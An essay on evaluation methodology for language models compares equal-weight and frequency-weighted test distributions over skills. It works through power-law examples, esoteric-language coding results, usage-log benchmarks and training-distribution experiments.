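# Designing test distributions to detect skills that training data covered unevenly

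## Skills, training frequency and what a test score averages

A language model learns to produce text or computer code from a very large collection of examples, called its training data. These examples cover skills unevenly. Python loops appear millions of times, while loops in a language that almost nobody uses hardly appear at all, so models tend to be good at Python and inconsistent in the obscure language. Developers and outside testers measure what a model can do with evaluations, which are sets of test questions with a rule for turning the answers into a score. The score depends on both the model and how the tester spreads the questions over skills, and people who design evaluations disagree about how to spread them.

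Programming languages are a convenient case because a tester can pose the same problem in each of them. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) asked models to solve 80 short problems, from adding two integers to counting inversions in a list, in Python, JavaScript and five "esoteric" languages, which were deliberately designed to be awkward. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. With one attempt per problem and only the documentation to help, it solved two of 80 in each of Brainfuck, Befunge-98 and Shakespeare, and none in Whitespace or Unlambda. On a test with equal numbers of problems in the seven languages, this model would score about 30%. If the problems were instead allotted by the number of public GitHub repositories tagged with each language (684,596 for Python, 11 for Shakespeare), it would score 99.8%. Sharma and Chopra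 don't report either average, but both can be calculated from their figures.

The low figures are for a model without tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), GPT-5.4 could run its programs and submit up to three times per problem, and it averaged 99.7% on four of the five esoteric languages. The choice between the two tests matters when a model's accuracy is uneven, so it would hardly matter at that score.

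### The suite score

An *item* is one test question or task. A *skill* is a kind of task, operation or fact that a model can master or fail to master separately from others; writing Befunge-98 is one, at least to a first approximation. The *training frequency* of a skill is the share of training examples that call on it, and the *test distribution* is the share of test items that each skill gets. Suppose that every item calls on exactly one skill. Write q_i for the share of items on skill i and a_i for the model's accuracy on them. The *suite score* is then

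S = Σ q_i a_i

where the sum runs over all skills and the shares add up to 1. An *equal-weight test* over K skills sets every q_i to 1/K. A *frequency-weighted test* sets q_i to the frequency of skill i, in training text or in use. Subtracting one score from the other gives

S_frequency − S_equal = Σ (q_i − 1/K) a_i

with the frequencies as q_i. The right-hand side is K times the covariance between frequency and accuracy. So the two tests disagree strongly when a model is accurate on just those skills that occur most, and they agree when accuracy has nothing to do with frequency.

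Both situations occur in practice. Lõo, Tavast and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental and computational study of an Estonian single-person word naming*, trained a simple linear model to predict the meaning of about 19,000 Estonian words from their spelling. It got 17.4% right when each word counted equally and 74.4% when words were weighted by their frequency in a large corpus. A neural network for the same task got 78.4% and 97.0%, a much smaller gap, because it had learned many more of the rare words. Weighting made even less difference in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan in 148 subjects. The model Qwen3.8-27B scored 82.19% on the full set and 80.1% when its results were weighted to match a sample of 150 items per subject. This small difference suggests that the model's accuracy had little to do with the number of items in a subject.

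Often nobody chose the shares on purpose. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) points out that the subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, differ so much in number of questions that a raw total doesn't summarize them fairly. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used five benchmarks. One of them, a collection of reasoning tasks called BBH, supplied 61% of the items they held out for checking predictions, so any pooled score on those items mostly reflects performance on BBH.

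A tester can correct some of this afterwards. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, divide an evaluation into selecting items, scoring each answer and aggregating the scores. A tester can set the shares q_i when selecting items or when aggregating scores, so anyone with the accuracy for each skill can recompute S under different shares. But recomputing can't add a skill that has no items, and if a skill has only two or three items, its a_i stays unreliable whatever its weight.

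### An example with 1,000 skills

Word frequencies often follow a *power law*, and skill frequencies probably do too. Under a power law, the i-th most frequent skill has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, where a is the exponent. The most frequent skills are the *head* of the distribution and the least frequent are its *tail*. With 1,000 skills and an exponent of 1, the ten most frequent skills account for 39% of all occurrences, and the 500 least frequent account for 9%.

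Now take a model that has mastered the 100 most frequent skills, with accuracy 1 on each, and has accuracy 0 on the other 900. (Why models tend to pick up frequent skills first is a matter for later.) An equal-weight test gives it 100/1,000, or 10%. A frequency-weighted test gives it

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000) = 5.19 / 7.49,

or about 69%. Suppose the model then learns another hundred skills. The effect on the frequency-weighted score depends on which hundred.

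| Skills mastered, by rank | Equal-weight score | Frequency-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 10% | 69.3% |
| 1 to 100 and 101 to 200 | 20% | 78.5% |
| 1 to 100 and 901 to 1,000 | 20% | 70.7% |

Learning skills 901 to 1,000 doubles the model's number of skills. The equal-weight score rises by 10 points, but the frequency-weighted score rises by about 1.4, which a tester could easily mistake for noise.

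The figure of 69% also depends on how steep the power law is. The original model would score 30% on the frequency-weighted test with an exponent of 0.5, and 92% with an exponent of 1.4; the equal-weight score would be 10% in both cases. An exponent near 1 is plausible. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, conjecture that models learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that each is either learned or not. They write a model's expected prediction error as a sum over quanta, weighted by how often each is needed for prediction. This is the suite score's formula with errors in place of accuracies. Their theory implies an exponent of about 1.08, based on how quickly error falls with size in Pythia, a family of openly released models. They describe their evidence on real language models as tentative.

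### Typical use, number of skills, one particular skill

People use test results to try to answer at least three different questions: how well the model serves typical use, how many skills it has, and whether it has one particular skill.

For a test of typical use, each skill's share should match how often users call on it. If users of the model in the example call on skill i in proportion to 1/i, the model serves them 69% of the time and fails them the other 31%, when they need one of the 900 skills it lacks. Weighting by use gives a higher score than counting each skill once only when the model tends to be better at the skills people use more. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates the opposite case with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are the dangerous ones. Counting each span once gives an average of 5 metres, which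 makes the bridge look safer than it is to walk across. Someone crossing it spends 80% of the way on long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres.

An equal-weight score is enough to find the number of skills mastered, since a score of 10% on 1,000 skills means 100 are mastered. This works because mastery in the example is all or nothing. With partial accuracies, an equal-weight score of 50% could mean full mastery of half the skills or 50% accuracy on every skill.

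No average settles whether a model has one particular skill. If a model has mastered everything except the skill of rank 950, its equal-weight score is 99.9% and its frequency-weighted score 99.99%. Someone who cares about that skill needs a_950 itself, and enough items on it to conclude at a stated error rate that the model has the skill, which is called *detection*. The Taiwanese benchmark shows how far a particular a_i can lie from S. Behind Qwen3.8-27B's 82.19% are accuracies of 97–98% on clinical medicine subjects and 43–50% on a group of law subjects that includes tax law and civil procedure. A tax lawyer in Taipei learns very little from the 82%. (Even the 43–50% needs care. The benchmark's software could read an answer in only 64–75% of cases in the law group, because the model often used up its output allowance without committing to one.)

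### Training frequency and frequency of use

A skill can be rare in training data but common in use. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra mention programming languages and configuration files that exist only inside one company. Public text contains nothing about them, yet the company's engineers may need them all day. Conversely, the web is full of cookie notices, but few people ask a model to write one. A "frequency-weighted" score is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says whether the weights come from use or from training data. Frequency of use matters for judging how well the model serves people, while training frequency is at most a clue to what the model failed to learn.

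Neither is easy to observe. Users differ most in the tail of the distribution, so "typical use" may not describe any actual user well. Lõo and colleagues make this point about vocabulary: nearly all speakers know the frequent words, but knowledge of the rare ones depends on a person's work and hobbies. A corpus therefore overstates how many words any one speaker knows and how often that speaker uses the less common ones.

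Companies seldom publish the training data of their leading models, so researchers estimate training frequency from public stand-ins such as GitHub's repository tags. These stand-ins can mislead. One example involves shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In C4, a public collection of web text, a shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded shifts of 1 and 3 better than shifts of 13. The paper suggests this is because GPT-4's training data had a different mix of documents from C4, with fewer of the online forums where the 13-place shift is popular.

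### Where one skill ends and another begins

All of this assumes a list of skills, and the list is partly a matter of choice. Decoding shift ciphers could count as one skill or as 25, one for each possible shift. In the same 2023 experiments, GPT-4 scored 0.50 or above on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 0.03 on every other shift. If decoding counts as one skill and the test items are spread evenly over the shifts, GPT-4's accuracy is between 6% and 15%, which suggests that it mostly lacks the skill. If each shift counts as a separate skill, GPT-4 has some command of three and almost none of the other 22. The finer list seems to describe GPT-4 better as people prompted it then, but a year later it would have been the worse description. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 averaged 32% across shifts with one step-by-step prompt and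 was nearly perfect with another that had it work with numbers. With the numerical prompt, one general skill covers all 25 shifts.

Whether writing Brainfuck is a separate skill from writing Python also depends on which tools the tester allows and how the model may use them. GPT-5.4 solved two of the 80 Brainfuck problems from documentation alone. It solved 29 when it had an interpreter to test its code but had to write the Brainfuck by hand, and 79 when it could write a Python program that printed the Brainfuck.

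The choice of skill list affects equal-weight scores far more than frequency-weighted ones. Merging the five esoteric languages into one skill, on which GPT-5.4 averages 1.5% accuracy without tools, raises the opening case's equal-weight score from 30% to 67%. The frequency-weighted score stays at 99.8% because the merged skill's frequency is the sum of the five languages' frequencies.

Automatic methods still require a choice of which skills to list. Arda and colleagues had a language model name the skills behind 9,523 items and got 13,276 different labels, which they merged into 100 clusters after trying numbers from 50 to 500. Human annotators accepted 83.6% of a sample of the matches between skills and items, so the list is sensible, but other lists would be too. The labelling produced an average of 2.9 labels per item, which strains the assumption that each item calls on a single skill.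 When a model fails an item that calls on several skills, the failure alone does not show which one was missing.

People who accept all of this still disagree about how to distribute test items across skills. Some would test each skill in proportion to how often it occurs. *Frequency effects in Linear Discriminative Learning* (2023) gives a similar reason for vocabulary, which is that understanding a frequent word matters much more in practice than understanding a rare one. Others would give every skill the same share, so that strength in a few common areas isn't mistaken for broad competence. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) warns that an aggregate score can misrepresent that competence. Others would add items where failures are likely or results uncertain. In a similar approach, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) gives rare facts more weight than common ones, and Hofmann and colleagues pick the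 items most informative about the model being tested. Still others would first measure which skills the items test at all, which is reasonable given that 36% of the 100 skills in Arda and colleagues' list had fewer than ten items each.

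## The case for testing skills as often as they occur

If a tester could draw items at random from everything people will ask a model to do next month, the share the model got right would estimate the share of those requests it will handle correctly. Each skill would appear on the test about as often as people need it, so rarely needed skills would almost never come up. Supporters of frequency-weighted tests think most people want a score to estimate how often a model will handle requests correctly, and much of their case rests on the principles of ordinary survey sampling.

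With n items drawn independently, the score has an expected value of S, where the shares q_i are the frequencies of use, and a standard error of

√(S(1 − S)/n).

The number of skills doesn't appear in this formula. The model in the 1,000-skill example, which serves 69% of use, would usually score within 3 points of 69% on a test of 1,000 items, and the same would be true if there were a million skills. The tester can also draw requests at random without knowing what the skills are. An equal-weight test requires a list of skills, and its score can change a lot when someone merges or splits them.

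A frequency-weighted score also counts errors the way users meet them. If a model fails at one skill a thousand times a day and at another once a month, a developer who can fix only one should usually fix the first, and the score rewards that choice. (This treats all errors as equally costly. They aren't, but a tester who knows the costs can multiply them in.)

### Counting every occurrence of a word

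Held-out loss is a familiar test of this kind. Developers set aside some of the text they collected for training, then measure the probability p that the trained model gives to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. The loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens. Every occurrence counts once, so a word's weight in the average is proportional to how often it appears in the text.

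*Frequency effects in Linear Discriminative Learning* applies the same idea to whole words and shows how much difference it can make. The study compares two ways of fitting a simple model that predicts the meanings of 13,669 Dutch words from their spelling. Endstate learning fits the model as if a learner had met every word equally and infinitely often, while frequency-informed learning weights each word by its count in a large corpus.

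| Model | Accuracy, each word counted once | Accuracy, words weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Endstate learning | 67.8% | 43.7% |
| Frequency-informed learning | 5.1% | 79.8% |

The second model gets only about 700 words right, but those words make up four-fifths of all occurrences. *De* ("the") alone makes up 7%. Anyone who had to read a Dutch newspaper with one of these models would pick the second. The researchers compare this to language teaching, which generally starts with the most frequent words.

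A reviewer objected that the weighted figure mostly reflects words like *the* and *of*. The researchers replied that people have to learn those words too. They added that Finnish uses case endings for much of what English does with prepositions, so leaving such words out would make scores incomparable across languages. But they would count each form once for other purposes, such as testing whether a model can handle the rare inflected forms of familiar Estonian or Russian words.

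Each model does better under the weighting used to fit it. Endstate learning minimises error when every word counts once, and frequency-informed learning minimises error when words count by frequency, so the reversal doesn't show which weighting is right. There is also some outside evidence, since the frequency-informed model better predicted how quickly people recognised Dutch words. That suggests it is more like a human reader, but not necessarily more useful to one.

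The ranking of neural language models can change in a similar way, though less dramatically. Dudy and Bedrick (2020), in *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?*, had four models predict each next word in 60 held-out Wikipedia articles. The original 2018 GPT predicted 29.4% of occurrences correctly, and RoBERTa predicted 28.2%. GPT also did better on perplexity, a measure closely related to held-out loss. But RoBERTa correctly predicted 24.7% of the distinct words at least once, compared with 16.0% for GPT. Dudy and Bedrick worry that models that neglect rare words will write dull, repetitive text. If that's right, users would notice the neglect constantly, even though each rare word hardly affects the loss.

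### Why a test drawn from training text is easy

Held-out loss weights words by how often they appear in training text, not by how often they come up in use. This weighting favours the model, because most of the test items then cover skills that were common in its training data.

Let p_i be the training frequency of skill i, K the number of skills and m the number of training examples, each calling on one skill. Skill i then has m p_i training examples. An item drawn equally lands on each skill with probability 1/K, so on average its skill has

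Σ (1/K) × m p_i = m/K

training examples. An item drawn at training frequency lands on skill i with probability p_i, so on average its skill has

Σ p_i × m p_i = m Σ p_i²

training examples. Dividing the second average by the first gives K Σ p_i². In the 1,000-skill example p_i is 1/(7.4855 i), and the sum of 1/i² from 1 to 1,000 is 1.6439, so the ratio is

1,000 × 1.6439 / 7.4855² ≈ 29.

With a million training examples, the skill tested by an item has an average of 1,000 examples if every skill is equally likely to be tested, and about 29,300 if skills are tested as often as they occur in training.

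The factor of 29 does not seem to come only from the most frequent skill, even though that skill contributes about 60% of that second average, because the medians also differ by a factor of about 21. The median item drawn at training frequency tests the skill of rank 24, which has about 5,600 training examples, while the median item drawn with all skills equally likely tests a skill near rank 500, which has about 270. The steepness of the power law matters more, since the factor of 29 would fall to about 2 with an exponent of 0.5 and rise to over 140 with an exponent of 1.4.

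Lauer (1995), in *Conserving Fuel in Statistical Language Learning*, made an early version of this argument, and for him it was good news, because he wanted to know how little training text a language system could get by on. His learner sorted training examples into bins, one for each distinct input, and then gave whichever answer it had seen most often in that bin. Since inputs in language are so unequal in frequency, a typical test case falls into a bin with many training examples. (His printed approximation would give a factor of about 40 for 1,000 bins. It has 0.56 where the derivation requires 1.78.)

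Lauer also ran simulations with 10,000 bins, in which the lowest possible error rate was 10%. To reach 15%, the learner needed an average of four training examples per bin when the bins were equally likely and three when they followed a power law. That reduction is small compared with the factor of about 170 for 10,000 bins, because most of the extra examples go to bins that already have more than enough. So a factor of 29 in practice need not bring a comparable advantage in accuracy. With plentiful data, the error rate was higher for the power-law bins than for the equally likely ones, which Lauer tentatively attributes to very rare bins that take longer to learn.

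A defender of frequency weighting can accept all of this and reply that the test is no easier than actual use. If use follows training frequency, users' requests also concern skills with 29 times as many training examples, so the high score is accurate.

A problem arises when use doesn't follow training frequency. Suppose a company's requests follow the same power law, but the ranking of skills by frequency is unrelated to their ranking in training. A model that has mastered the 100 skills most frequent in training would then serve 10% of the company's requests, averaged over all possible rankings, instead of 69%. Gans describes a related case, a bridge whose spans stand for the gaps between points where the model knows the answer. If these points lie at random places and users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge, the gap around a task is on average twice as wide as the average gap. The arithmetic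 is the same as for the factor of 29, but here users' tasks fall disproportionately in the wider gaps in what the model knows.

### Benchmarks that sample no known population

Held-out text is at least a random sample from some distribution, but few benchmarks are. This is the main objection to treating benchmark scores as estimates of performance in use. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that a plain average over items treats them as representative of a target distribution, which usually nobody has defined.

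To see how much this mattered, they took four benchmarks and recalculated the scores of models now long out of date, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, under 100,000 random sets of item weights. Scores shifted by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and up to 3% on the fourth, the news summarisation test CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage, the top two models changed places in about half of the weightings. On CNN/Daily Mail, reversals occurred in fewer than 0.01%.

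The ANLI result is less serious than it sounds. Ailem and colleagues drew their weights uniformly from all sets of positive weights that add up to 1. This procedure is the Bayesian bootstrap, which statisticians use to show the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of items. If two models swap places in half of such draws, they were practically tied to begin with. The 10% shifts are about what chance would produce. For a model with 80% accuracy on 1,200 items, 100,000 draws would give scores spanning roughly ten points.

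However, random weights understate how much a real change of population could affect the results. Each item's weight is drawn independently, so the weights mostly average out within a skill. If 100 of the 1,200 items tested arithmetic, arithmetic would get between 7% and 10% of the total weight in most draws, but an accountant might want it to get half. Ailem and colleagues also tried more systematic weights, based on clusters of items that models tended to get right or wrong together. Under those weights, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking, which seems to me more worrying than the swap at the top of ANLI.

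*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) states the objection as a theorem. It places items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the benchmark's difficulty distribution with the one a tester wants. This distance is roughly how far the items would have to move along the scale, on average, for the two distributions to match. The theorem shows that this distance controls how far a benchmark can distort the difference between two models, and how stable their ranking is. The theorem only helps testers who can specify the distribution they want, and they need a population to do that.

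### Tests built from usage logs

The natural reply is that the population exists, in the logs of companies that run models, and that these logs can supply the weights. Several groups tried this in 2026. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, started from 76,155 work sessions with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. They turned 281 sessions into tasks that software can check. Besides the plain average over tasks, they define a weighted score,

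S = Σ p̂(c) × (pass rate on tasks in category c),

where p̂(c) is the estimated share of sessions in category c. This is the suite score with its shares taken from observed use. The 281 tasks alone wouldn't quite give it, because rare categories received a guaranteed minimum number of tasks.

Lv and colleagues also measured how much existing tests differ from this population. About 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, would have to change category to match the logs. The figure was about 97% for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 27% for their own test. All the sessions came from employees of one organisation, so a high figure means only that a test is unlike that organisation's work.

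In this case, giving 31 subtasks equal weight instead of averaging over tasks made little difference. None of the 14 models scored lower, and none gained more than 2.9 points. At least at the level of these subtasks, accuracy was only weakly related to how common the work was.

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) came closer to a simple random sample. They drew 200 sessions uniformly from about 18,000 on K-Dense Web, a service for scientists, and gave the first message of each, with any attached files, to nine models. They dropped 22 sessions that at least one model did not complete, since some models refuse certain requests on safety grounds. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but the score no longer counts refusals, which users encounter in practice.

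Real requests also come without an answer key, so Brueckner and colleagues used three language models as judges. They found that the judges' rankings of the nine models largely agreed, but the overall levels of the scores they gave didn't. They therefore treat the ranking as reproducible and the level as dependent on the judging method. This is a problem for the argument from representativeness, because the reason for sampling real use was to estimate a level.

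A developer with access to its own logs can check such an estimate against what happens later, whereas an exam-style benchmark yields no prediction to check this way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, from August 2025 to March 2026, to study how well the researchers could forecast the rate at which GPT-5-series models misbehave after release. They made their predictions for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes. But their sample leaves out conversations with attachments and users who don't allow their data to be used for improving models. The missing attachments could be a large gap in some kinds of work, since 70% of the scientists' sessions in K-Bench had at least one file attached.

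A test can also be drawn from logs without preserving how often each kind of request occurs. *Prosa* (2026) started from 3.2 million conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and cut them down to 1,000 from Brazil. It removed requests whose results nobody could verify, as well as redundant ones. Frequent requests are repeated ones, so removing the repeats made the test a poor guide to typical use. Lv and colleagues kept the mix of task types close to that of the logs, but they too left out tasks that depended on passwords, private services or a graphical interface, or that called for aesthetic judgement. Models may well do worse on requests that are hard to check, and a test that leaves those requests out can't measure this.

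How often a skill appears in usage logs also depends on whose logs they are. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes WildChat's users as people who opted in through Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, between April 2023 and May 2024. According to *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), programming dominates both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of the high-use prompts in a dataset from Anthropic concern technical assistance, although people also commonly use models to write emails and summarise long documents. Logs from a single workplace are narrower still. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) draws its 852 tasks from an AI startup with just over a hundred employees, where product and engineering work make up the largest blocks and finance and personnel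 work are in the tail. A hospital that wanted test weights to match its own use would need its own logs.

Even perfect logs record only what people ask, and people stop asking questions that a model answers badly. Gans considers a walker who can see where a bridge's pylons stand, and so crosses the 2-metre spans and avoids the 8-metre ones. A test based on that walker's route would find nothing wrong with the bridge. Similarly, if a company's engineers stopped asking a model about their in-house language after a few bad answers, that language would almost disappear from the logs, and the model would score higher on the next test built from those logs.

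## The case for testing every skill equally

If an equal-weight test includes the company's in-house language in its list, that language keeps getting 1/K of the items even if the engineers stop asking about it. Supporters consider this the main advantage of equal weights. The shares depend only on the list, which stays the same when users change their habits or developers change their training data.

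A fixed list also allows fair comparisons between models trained on different data. Suppose two developers cover the same 1,000 skills, each following the power law of the earlier example, but a skill's rank in one training set has nothing to do with its rank in the other. Each model masters the 100 skills most frequent in its own training data. On a test drawn at the first model's training frequencies, the first model scores 69% and the second about 10% on average. A test drawn at the second model's frequencies reverses the result. An equal-weight test gives both models 10%, which is right if the question is how many skills they have. (Weights taken from use would also avoid favouring either training set, but the tester would need logs to get them.)

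Equal weights also give the same credit for every skill gained. Under frequency weighting, the 101st most common skill adds about ten times as much to the score as the 1,000th, so a developer trying to raise that score has little reason to work on rare skills.

There is some evidence that models differ most on items that are rare in their training data. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) built a test of rare words for BabyLM, a challenge in which researchers train language models on small amounts of text. They thought the challenge's existing measures focused too much on frequent words. The training texts, of 10 million and 100 million words, were available, so they could choose test words by how often each word appeared in training. They tested 16 models from the challenge's leaderboard and report that the differences between model designs were much larger on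 rare words than on frequent ones. A test dominated by frequent words would have made those designs look more alike than they were.

### Training on one distribution and testing on another

The two Dutch word models each did better under the weighting used to fit them. But in several controlled experiments in *The Power of Power Law* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), models trained on power-law frequencies did better on equal-weight tests than models trained on equal frequencies. An equal-weight test therefore does not necessarily favor developers who spread their training examples equally over skills.

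In one experiment, Wang and colleagues tested a model on arithmetic expressions that it had to solve without writing any intermediate steps. Each expression had four operations on whole numbers from 1 to 50, such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3. They treated a number together with its operation, such as "+3", as a skill. They trained two versions of a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) from scratch. For the first, all 50 numbers were equally likely to appear in the training expressions. For the second, the numbers followed a power law with an exponent of 1, so the most frequent appeared 50 times as often as the rarest. They shuffled the numbers before ranking them so that small, easy numbers would not automatically be the most frequent.

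Both versions were then tested on 100,000 expressions in which all numbers were equally likely. Over four training runs of each, the model got about 82% right after power-law training and about 64% after equal-frequency training. Each expression calls on several skills, so these percentages don't measure the share of skills mastered. If a model got an expression right exactly when it had mastered all five numbers in it, 82% would correspond to about 48 of the 50 numbers and 64% to about 46, so the 18-point gap could come from two or three numbers.

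The contrast was sharper in a task about permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. There are 120 of these. Given four of them in sequence, the model had to produce the single permutation that results from applying all four in order, again without intermediate steps. A small transformer, the standard design for language models, learned to do this almost perfectly when the training permutations followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, but failed to learn the task when all 120 were equally likely.

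That failure depends on the training procedure as well as the equal frequencies. When Wang and colleagues also trained on easier problems with one, two or three permutations, the model eventually learned with equal frequencies. Its progress still stalled at times, and power-law training largely removed the stalls.

Two further tasks used ordinary words. In the first, a model learned facts about 20 or 50 invented people, then answered questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Alice?", but with three or four relations instead of two. The 20 relations were the skills. In the second, a model with 124 million parameters solved synthetic school mathematics problems with two to eight operations, and the numbers were the skills. In both tasks, skill frequencies followed a power law with exponent 1 in training and were equal in testing. Over three runs of each task, power-law training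 generally brought the models to high accuracy with fewer examples.

Theoretical work suggests that the effect extends beyond these tasks. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift is Good*, show that training proportions that differ from the test proportions can improve test performance in many settings, even when learning one component doesn't help with the others. However, *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) finds that, for a form of linear regression, samples from a shifted distribution can be more informative about the target than the same number of target samples, or much less informative, depending on the direction of the shift.

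A developer who wants a high equal-weight score might therefore do better to train on unequal frequencies. The arithmetic experiment also shows why a researcher comparing training methods might choose equal weights even with no view about what users need. If Wang and colleagues had tested on power-law expressions, the model trained on them would have had the advantage of familiar items, so its lead would have been little evidence that its training method was better. Instead, they drew the test items in the same way as the other model's training data, and the power-law model still led.

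### How frequent skills help rare ones

Wang and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified task. There are d skills, and each has a hidden value of +1 or −1. A training example names k skills and gives the product of their values, and the model has to work out the individual values from many such products. Write p_j for the training frequency of skill j, v_j for its true value and w_j for the model's current estimate. On average, a training step changes w_j by an amount proportional to

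k p_j (A^(k−1) v_j − B^(k−1) w_j),

where A = Σ p_i w_i v_i and B = Σ p_i w_i².

A measures how well the estimates agree with the true values, with each skill weighted by its frequency. It is raised to the power k − 1 because a product gives information about one skill only to the extent that the model has already partly learned the other k − 1. If the estimates start out small, B is much smaller still, and the first term in the brackets dominates.

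The estimates start out random, so A starts close to zero, and how close depends on the training distribution. With equal frequencies, the agreements and disagreements over all d skills nearly cancel, and A shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Under a steep power law, a few head skills dominate the sum, so much less cancels. For 120 skills, four skills per example and an exponent of 1.5, A is typically about five times as large as with equal frequencies, so A³ is about 120 times as large. The rarest of the 120 skills appears only 4% as often as it would with equal frequencies, but the larger A³ more than compensates, making the first update to its estimate about 4.5 times as strong.

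Learning then goes through three stages. First, the model leaves its starting point, where equal-frequency training can get stuck, and begins to learn the head skills. Then, as those estimates improve, A grows, which makes every remaining skill easier to learn, including the tail skills. Finally, once the model has partly learned every skill, A can't grow much further, and rarity slows learning again because tail skills appear in too few examples for the last errors on them to disappear quickly.

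To check this on the permutation task, Wang and colleagues measured the gradient for items with one tail permutation and three others. The gradient determines how strongly an item changes the model during training. After the model had begun to learn the head permutations, the gradient was much larger when the other three came from the head than when they came from the middle ranks, as the simplified task predicts. This result does not establish whether large models trained on real text also learn frequent skills before rare ones.

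The exponent has to be large enough to start this process, but a larger one slows the final stage. Wang and colleagues tried five exponents on the permutation task, ranking the permutations in a fixed order that seems to have favoured learning. Exponents of 0.5 and 0.75 failed, while 1, 1.25 and 1.5 worked. Learning started fastest with 1.5 but had fallen behind by the end of training. When they ranked the permutations at random instead, an exponent of 1 was apparently too small as well. They also grouped the permutations into between 5 and 60 bands, with a power law across the bands and equal frequencies within each. Learning was slower with fewer bands.

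Their theorems don't guarantee the advantage that the power law showed in the two experiments. With equal frequencies, the simplified task requires on the order of d^(k/2) examples, unless the learner has an enormous amount of computation. With a power law whose exponent a is above 1, about d^(2a) examples are enough. The second number is smaller only if k is greater than 4a. In the permutation task k was 4 and 4a was 6, and in the arithmetic task both were 4. The stages that the theorems describe may well still explain the advantage.

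All the models were small and trained from scratch on synthetic data, and Wang and colleagues leave real-world skills to future work. Rare skills may fare worse in natural language. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues tested whether models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters while growing up had learned a rare English construction, the "let alone" in "he can't walk, let alone run". The models generalised to its form but not its meaning, so learning frequent constructions may teach a model only part of a rare one.

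### Accuracy by band of rank

An equal-weight average can still hide which skills a model lacks. In the permutation task, Wang and colleagues divided the 120 permutations by rank into five bands of 24 and tracked the model's accuracy on each. Accuracy rose much more slowly on the tail bands than on the head band. For the arithmetic task they report only the average, so it's unclear whether the power-law model's remaining errors, about 18% of the test, mostly involve rare numbers, though their account of the final stage suggests they do.

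The main results come from equal-weight tests, but for the permutation task, several curves labelled as averages in their appendix follow the training distribution instead. The two kinds of average can differ greatly. With an exponent of 1.5, the 24 head permutations account for 91% of the permutations drawn in training. Suppose a model could combine those 24 correctly but failed whenever any other appeared. The model would score 68% on items drawn as in training, because that is how often they use only head permutations (0.909⁴). It would score 0.16% on an equal-weight test, where only one item in 625 uses head permutations alone.

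The results by band are incomplete too. An item counts towards the head band only if all four of its permutations come from that band. If the other bands work the same way, the five together cover 0.8% of the items that an equal-weight test would draw. The rest mix permutations from different bands, and a model's accuracy on them may not fall between its accuracy on the head and on the tail.

### A fixed number of items for each band

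Few testers will have a complete list of 120 equally difficult skills. When there are thousands of skills, a tester can more easily divide them into frequency bands and fix the number of items in each, which makes a stratified test. Such a test gives equal shares to bands rather than to skills. If the 1,000 skills in the earlier example were split into the top 100 and the remaining 900, with the same number of items in each band, a head skill would get nine times as many items as a tail skill. Reporting each band separately avoids this problem, because nobody has to decide how much each band should count.

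White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, made a test of this kind for English grammar. They started from BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other breaks a rule, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". BLiMP has 67 types of pair, each targeting a particular contrast. They kept the contrasts but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with words from one of three frequency bands, so the contrast between *this* and *these* could appear with *book* or with *reformist*. They left function words and names unchanged. They generated 1,000 pairs for each type in each band and weighted every type equally when averaging.

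They also measured the models' judgments in three ways. The usual method counts a model as correct if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. The framed version makes the same comparison after adding a line before each sentence that says it is grammatically acceptable. The yes/no version asks the model about each sentence and compares the probabilities of "Yes". The table gives averages, calculated from their results, for six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions.

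| Band | Occurrences per million words | Sentence probability | Framed sentence | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 to 316 | 77.4% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| Tail | 0.25 to 1.6 | 76.9% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| Extreme tail | 0.016 to 0.16 | 75.9% | 79.3% | 79.2% |

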